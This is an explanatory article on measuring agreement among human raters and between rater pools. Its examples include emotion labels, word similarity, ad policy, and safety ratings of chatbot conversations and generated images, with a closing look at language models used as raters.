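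Wong and colleagues attributed the negative κx for contentment to estimation error, without giving a confidence interval. In the smaller set, Inel and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.09 between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur on contentment, with a p-value of 0.002, so the negative relationship may be real, though slight. But the same table has about 180 p-values, so an occasional chance result is to be expected. Either way, raters in the two cities do not agree. The release leaves out the videos, so other researchers can't look at the faces to find out why.

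The 2021 analysis left out IRep's fourth pool, which consists of international raters. Inel and colleagues compared the whole set of emotions each rater ticked, with partial credit for overlap. They found an IRR of 0.13 in this pool, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities. They concluded that the disagreement comes from the raters' diverse backgrounds, and advise collecting such data from separate pools of demographically similar people.

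That may be right, but the comparison has a confound. The international raters worked on a different platform with slightly different answer options, so their data are "not a strict replication", according to the dataset's documentation as copied on Gitstar Ranking, a site that ranks software repositories. Inel and colleagues also write that the international pool had the lowest IRR for almost all emotions, but in their table this is true of 19 out of 30.

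### Nine repeated datasets

IRep was one of nine datasets in the 2023 paper, all of which had been through at least three rounds of rating.

| Task | Items | Raters per item | Rounds | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in news videos (five datasets) | 59 to 969 | 15 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Facial expressions (IRep) | about 1,090 | 2 | 4 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Problems in product reviews | 20 | at least 68 | 5 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
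| Topics of crisis tweets | 20 | at least 68 | 5 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Word similarity (WordSim-353) | 353 | 13 to 16 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.59 |

The news videos are the best evidence against rejecting data because of a low IRR. Raters watched ten short broadcasts and picked the relevant concepts from a list that software had extracted. They did this in rounds at least three months apart. Every IRR was below 0.45, but agreement between rounds was about as high as agreement within them, and the share of raters who picked each concept had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 between rounds. People disagree about what is relevant in a news report, and the pattern of disagreement was similar in each round. However, raters could take part in more than one round, so some of the consistency may come from the same people giving the same answers.

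Inel and colleagues also estimated how many raters each task needs. They drew random subsets of raters and looked for the smallest subset size at which the IRR hardly varied between draws. This was 6 raters for the largest set of video concepts, 14 for the smallest, and around 90 for both the reviews and the tweets. The number needed seems to depend mostly on how many items there were. Raters agreed far better about the tweets than about the reviews, yet both tasks, which had only 20 items each, apparently needed about 90 raters. The procedure estimates how many raters it takes to measure the IRR precisely, not how many it takes to get a dependable label.

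### Why averages are more reliable

Many projects collect several ratings per item and use only the average, but report the IRR, which measures the reliability of single ratings. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) proposed reporting the reliability of the average as well. They call it k-rater reliability, where $k$ is the number of ratings in each average.

Wong and Paritosh's test case was WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to check whether software can judge how similar two words are. In the original data, 13 people rated every pair, and researchers use the mean score. Wong and Paritosh had crowd workers rate all the pairs in two separate replications, with 13 ratings per pair in each. They then took $k$ ratings per pair at random from each replication, averaged them, and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages. Agreement was 0.574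 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13 ratings.

Averaging raises reliability because it reduces noise. If the noise in each rating is independent, an average of $k$ ratings keeps all the variation between items but has only $1/k$ of the noise variance. The Spearman–Brown formula in the previous section follows from this. For an IRR of 0.574 and 13 raters, the formula predicts 0.946, very close to the 0.940 that Wong and Paritosh measured. For the original WordSim ratings, with an IRR of 0.590, it gives 0.95, matching the value they found by two other methods. They could predict the whole curve from only two ratings per item, while measuring it directly up to $k$ = 13 took 26 ratings per item.

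The formula also explains the high correlations in the news-video data. With 15 raters and an IRR of 0.40, it predicts a correlation of 0.91 between the averages from two rounds, and Inel and colleagues observed 0.90. With two raters, as in IRep, the same IRR would give a correlation of only 0.57. Inel and colleagues' scorecard rates stability between rounds "high" for the video concepts and "low" for IRep, partly because the video concepts had 15 raters and IRep had two.

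Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before. From a starting value of 0.574, reliability rises to 0.80 with three raters, 0.87 with five and 0.95 with 13. For awe, which has an IRR of 0.12, reaching 0.80 would take 30 raters.

With enough raters, the average rating for almost any task can reach a fixed reliability threshold. Even contemplation in Mexico City, with an IRR of 0.05, would pass 0.6 with about 30 raters per video. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the Landis and Koch bands should apply to averages. They recommend publishing both IRR and k-rater reliability, since the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that people use. The formula applies only to means, and they know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a researcher using those has to replicate the ratings or simulate a replication by resampling them.

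Projects seldom collect enough ratings to benefit much. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, note that test sets usually combine three to five labels per item by plurality vote. They simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse, to find the fewest total ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. The design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

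Those simulations assumed that ratings of different items were independent, but in most datasets the same people rate many items and bring the same quirks to each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one dataset, where raters rated online comments in batches of 20, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Ignoring who gave which rating therefore makes results look more certain than they are.

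### What averaging cannot repair

Adding more raters from one pool only improves the estimate of what that pool thinks. With 13 raters per video, the average contentment ratings would have a reliability of about 0.91 in Mexico City and 0.96 in Kuala Lumpur, but the two cities' averages would still be unrelated to each other. A researcher with data from only one city would see excellent reliability and couldn't tell that the other city's ratings were unrelated.

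An average also hides how much the raters disagreed. In the original WordSim data, "precedent" and "antecedent" have a mean similarity of 6.04 out of 10, which looks moderate. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) point out in *Metrology for AI* that individual scores for this pair ranged from 0 to 9.5.

A reliable average can also become incorrect as the world changes. Welty and colleagues had WordSim rated again in two new rounds, nearly 20 years after the original. The IRR changed little, from 0.59 in the original to 0.59 and 0.52 in the new rounds. But the mean similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. For "Maradona" and "football", the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, probably because some of the newer raters didn't know who Maradona was.

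Cross-replication reliability detects this drift. Inel and colleagues report a κx of 0.53 between the two new rounds, and of 0.49 and 0.44 between the original and each new round. Normalised using the IRRs in their paper, these values become 0.99 between the new rounds and roughly 0.8 between each new round and the original. The drift affects comparisons of scores across versions of the benchmark. Welty and colleagues tested four word-similarity systems against all three sets of ratings. The systems ranked in the same order each time, but the weakest scored higher against the original ratings than the strongest did against the second new round.

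## Using the method on safety and evaluation ratings

Replicating a whole dataset is expensive, so Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted raters re-rate a random subset of the items. These raters might be linguists, medical experts, well-calibrated crowd workers or the researchers themselves.

### Checking a crowd against trusted raters

The researcher first compares the IRRs of the two pools, which requires at least two ratings per item from each pool. Both IRRs should come from the same subset of items, so that differences between items cannot explain a gap. A crowd IRR far above the trusted one may be a sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines, the problems suspected in Kuala Lumpur. A crowd IRR far below it may be a sign of vague guidelines or unqualified workers, but it may also just reflect a more varied group of people. Wong and colleagues do not say how big a gap should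 cause concern.

The two pools can have similar IRRs and still disagree with each other, so the next step is to check whether normalised κx is close to 1.

Wong and colleagues also suggest dividing κx by the experts' IRR alone, which suits a project that will use single crowd ratings. Suppose the crowd's IRR is 0.3, the experts' is 0.6 and normalised κx is 1. Then κx is √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.42, and dividing it by 0.6 gives about 0.71. The averages of the two pools match, but the chance-corrected agreement between a single crowd worker and an expert is only about 71% of that between two experts.

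The more common check scores crowd workers against experts' "gold" labels, which treats the experts' answers as correct. Suppose two experts each say yes to half the items and have an IRR of 0.6, so they agree on 80% of the items. If one expert's answers become the gold labels, the other expert scores only 80%. A crowd worker who scores 78% seems to be wrong about more than a fifth of the items, but agrees with the first expert almost as often as the second expert does. If the worker also says yes half the time, κx is 0.56, or 93% of the experts' IRR.

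The same procedure can test whether labels added to a dataset are consistent with the old ones. Researchers who extended ImageNet matched the proportion of yes votes in each class of image. Wong and colleagues object that this does not control for the effect of a new rating platform, and propose checking that the two sets of labels have similar IRR and a high normalised κx.

### Google's advertising case

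Google needs people to judge whether ads break its policies, but it has too few experts to label them all. In a case study by Unofficial Google Data Science, two groups of general raters and a group of experts labelled the same several hundred ads. One group of general raters used the old labelling tools and the other used new ones.

The raters with the old tools agreed with each other more than the experts did, and considerably more than the raters with the new tools did. All three groups had an IRR above the 0.6 threshold, so the threshold could not have distinguished between them. Choosing the group with the highest IRR would have meant choosing the raters with the old tools.

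Unofficial Google Data Science used xCC, the model-based version of xRR, to compare each group with the experts, and the new tools did better. A single rater with the new tools was slightly closer to an expert than a single rater with the old tools, and the new group's average was much closer than the old group's. In an invented example, if the reliabilities are 0.80 for the experts, 0.90 for the old tools and 0.70 for the new, and normalised xCC is 0.80 for the old tools and 0.93 for the new, then the xCC values are 0.68 and 0.70. The gap in xCC is much smaller because the new group's ratings are noisier.

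The old-tools group also flagged more ads than the experts did, but uniform strictness does not affect normalised xCC. The group's lower value instead reflects disagreement with the experts about which ads were worst. The old tools may have led raters to make the same mistakes, though the post does not establish this. The post also assumes that raters were assigned tools at random. If they were not, differences between the raters could explain the result.

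### Comparing demographic groups

The second use of xRR has no trusted pool. Prabhakaran and colleagues wanted to know whether people of a particular age, gender or ethnicity rate content differently from everyone else. Their group association index (GAI) divides a group's IRR by its xRR with all the raters outside it:

$$GAI_A = \frac{IRR_A}{xRR(A, \text{everyone else})}$$

A GAI of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. They agree more with each other if the GAI is above 1, and more with outsiders if it is below 1.

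When two groups make up the whole pool, each is "everyone else" to the other, so the same xRR appears in both GAIs. If κx is the xRR coefficient, their product is

$$GAI_A \times GAI_B = \frac{IRR_A \times IRR_B}{\kappa_x^2} = \frac{1}{(\text{normalised } \kappa_x)^2}$$

Normalised κx therefore measures how similar the two groups are, and the separate GAIs show which group is more consistent. In the chatbot data described next, men have a GAI of 1.07 and women 0.92. Their product is 0.98, which corresponds to a normalised value of 1.01. Men and women tended toward the same ratings on the same conversations, but the women varied more among themselves.

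### Chatbot conversations

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GAI to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They used the ratings of 104 people in the United States, each of whom rated every conversation, and left out 19 others whom the dataset's creators considered unreliable. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater found any of 16 kinds of harm in it.

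Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. The five combinations of ethnicity and gender with a significant GAI were:

| Group | Raters | IRR | xRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

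The GAI of 0.54 for Asian women is not evidence that they had an unusual view of safety. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders, but noisy ratings would produce the same result. They do not report the IRR of everyone outside each group, though their figures for men and women imply that it is about 0.17 or 0.18. Normalised κx is then about 1.17 for Asian women and 0.89 for White men, which gives no evidence that the Asian women's average differed from everyone else's and modest evidence that the White men's did.

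With nine raters in each of these two groups, one or two unusual people could change either result. The number of tests is also a concern. The paper ran permutation tests, which shuffle the raters' demographic profiles, on 20 groups. Six had a significant GAI before correction for multiple testing: the five in the table and Latine raters as a whole. Only the White men's GAI remained significant after correction. The paper's p-value counts only the tail on the side where the result fell, so about one group in ten would pass the uncorrected 5% test by chance.

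The ratings were also imbalanced. Raters overall chose "safe" about twice as often as "unsafe", and White men did so nearly three times as often. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's high agreement to this preference. But the difference in strictness alone would lower normalised κx only to about 0.98, so it can't explain most of the gap. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that about 70% of raters typically chose the most popular answer, although the IRRs were near 0.2. They suggest that chance correction may overcompensate for the imbalance.

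Prabhakaran and colleagues decide which kinds of diversity matter most by taking the highest GAI among the groups on each demographic axis. This favours axes with many small groups, because the highest of ten noisy values tends to exceed the highest of two. In their second dataset, of offensive social media posts, raters who described their gender as "other" had a GAI of 2.17. That value is especially unstable, because the group had only 41 of the more than 4,000 raters and neither its IRR nor its xRR was significant.

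### Generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used a larger and more balanced pool of raters. Their DIVE dataset has ratings from 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, spread across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They rated 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. Each person rated about 50 pairs, giving one score for harm to themselves and another for harm to others. The group comparison used the higher of the two scores.

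The overall IRR was 0.24, partly because Rastogi and colleagues' selection favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. An IRR from DIVE is therefore a poor guide to how well people would agree on an ordinary sample of generated images.

The highest GAI was 1.39, for Black raters aged 18 to 27 ("GenZ"), followed by 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. Both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The GAI was 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over and 1.12 for all Black raters, so the overall figure doesn't show the difference between generations.

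One passage of the paper attributes the high GAI of Black raters to a "high XRR", meaning disagreement with others, and a "low IRR". The paper's tables show the reverse. GenZ Black raters had an IRR of 0.326 and an xRR of 0.235. That xRR is close to the overall IRR, so outsiders agreed with them about as much as people in the pool agreed with each other. GenZ Black raters agreed unusually often among themselves. If their average ratings had matched everyone else's, raters this consistent would have had an xRR of about 0.28. The shortfall corresponds to a normalised κx of about 0.84, which suggests a moderate difference in view.

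Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how such differences would affect a typical evaluation with five ratings per image. In the "bias" category, which had 450 pairs, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters would each flag 24 to 28 pairs that the rest of the pool would pass as safe.

### When disagreement counts as a defect

Both uses rely on the same ratio but interpret it in opposite ways. The check against a trusted pool divides κx by the experts' IRR, and GAI is the reciprocal of that ratio. If GenZ Black raters were the trusted pool, the check would give 0.235 / 0.326 = 0.72, and the researcher might conclude that the other raters needed better training. With no trusted pool, the same data give a GAI of 1.39, which is a reason to recruit more GenZ Black raters.

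The calculation does not determine which conclusion is right. Google wrote its advertising policy, so it can reasonably appoint experts to say what the policy means, but no one has comparable authority to decide whether an image is offensive.

Rastogi and colleagues reverse the usual roles and judge trained raters against the crowd. Raters trained in safety policy labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe and missed many "bias" images that the diverse raters considered harmful. If the policy raters were the standard, those images would count as false alarms by the crowd. The study could not separate the effect of the policy raters' training from that of their backgrounds, because their demographics were unknown.

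xRR has the same limitation. If one group of raters received worse instructions than another, its ratings could differ just as they would if its members held different values. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that "more work is needed to distinguish good from bad disagreement", and give a lack of training in one pool as an example of the bad kind. Significance tests can rule out some random noise, but poor training can produce a perfectly consistent difference.

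Researchers make part of this decision when they filter raters for quality, before they calculate a GAI. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times and then reviewed their answers by hand. A rater who clicks through without looking at the images can give the same answers as one who finds few of them harmful.

Other evidence can help explain why raters disagree. DIVE includes more than 5,000 comments in which raters explain their scores. A researcher can also change the guidelines and have the same items rated again. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this for a task about whether political texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules, agreement among three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, so much of the original disagreement probably came from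 the guidelines. However, the coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, who had developed the new rules and had already rated the texts once.

### Language models as raters

Researchers now also use large language models (LLMs) to rate text, which raises the question of how closely a model should agree with people. Nakamura and colleagues compare LLM-human agreement with human-human agreement on the same texts, in line with the xRR framework, but their main analysis uses Krippendorff's alpha rather than xRR. Thirteen models and the three human coders each rated 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks.

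| Tasks | Human-human agreement | LLM-human agreement, without the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

A fixed threshold would reject every model on the second set of tasks, even though the models agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive humans are "observationally equivalent" in this work. They note that their coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably set a higher standard.

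A model can also match human-human agreement by being only as good as one human rater, and still be worse than the small panel it replaces. Suppose that on each item 80% of people favour the same answer, and that this answer is yes for half the items. Two people then agree 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.36. A model that always gave the popular answer would agree with a random person 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60. To reach 0.36, a model needs to give the popular answer on only 80% of the items, whereas a majority vote of three people would give it on about 90%.

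Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, cite Wong and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds but do not use xRR for their results. They replaced one human grader of German student answers with a model and checked whether alpha among the graders fell. Alpha stayed the same or rose for 91 of 103 grading criteria. They also used the "alternative annotator test", a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human rater, and models passed it for 90 criteria. These results are for the best combination of model and prompt among the many they tried, so they overstate the models' performance unless the researchers chose that combination using separate answers.

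Safety benchmarks make similar comparisons in less detail. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, with two other models as judges. The judges agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94, but two models can share a bias just as two people can. Three humans also labelled 1,000 of the responses. Human-human and judge-human agreement were both lowest on the benchmark's "covert" prompts, so responses to them were probably hard for anyone to judge. The benchmark compares each judge with the humans' consensus, which is more reliable than one person's answer, so judge-human agreement should be higher than agreement between two individuals.

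*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human labels. Several people rated part of the sample so that the researchers could measure how well people agreed with each other. The 0.64 is hard to interpret without that comparison, since it would be excellent if two people reached 0.6 and disappointing if they reached 0.9.

Models can also imitate particular groups of raters, though the evidence from DIVE is weak. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model to score the images, and its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described a demographic group. But only the prompts with demographics included an explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, and this explanation may account for much of the improvement.

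### How many ratings each item needs

Group comparisons require more ratings than most datasets have. Calculating IRR within a group takes two ratings of the same item from that group, so five ratings per item are too few to provide a pair from each of three groups. Recent work on evaluation reaches a similar conclusion without using xRR. It examines whether a comparison of two models would come out the same way with new items and new raters.

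In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) find that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. The 2024 preprint of the same title gives examples from simulations on seven datasets. When the metric was the average error in the ratings, the smallest workable total number of ratings ranged from 200 to 10,000. In six of the seven datasets, the best way to distribute that total was to collect 50 or 100 ratings per item.

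The best design depends on the metric. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise adding items when the goal is to match the majority's answer, and adding raters when the full range of opinion matters. They consider about 1,000 ratings enough for a reproducible result if the design suits the metric.

In Pandita and colleagues' DICES-350 simulations that allow for each rater's habits, telling the better model from the worse by accuracy against the majority vote took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations. With a metric that compares the whole spread of answers, it took 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. Ten conversations cannot represent everything a chatbot might be asked, so a safety evaluation would need more, even if ten are enough for the significance test.
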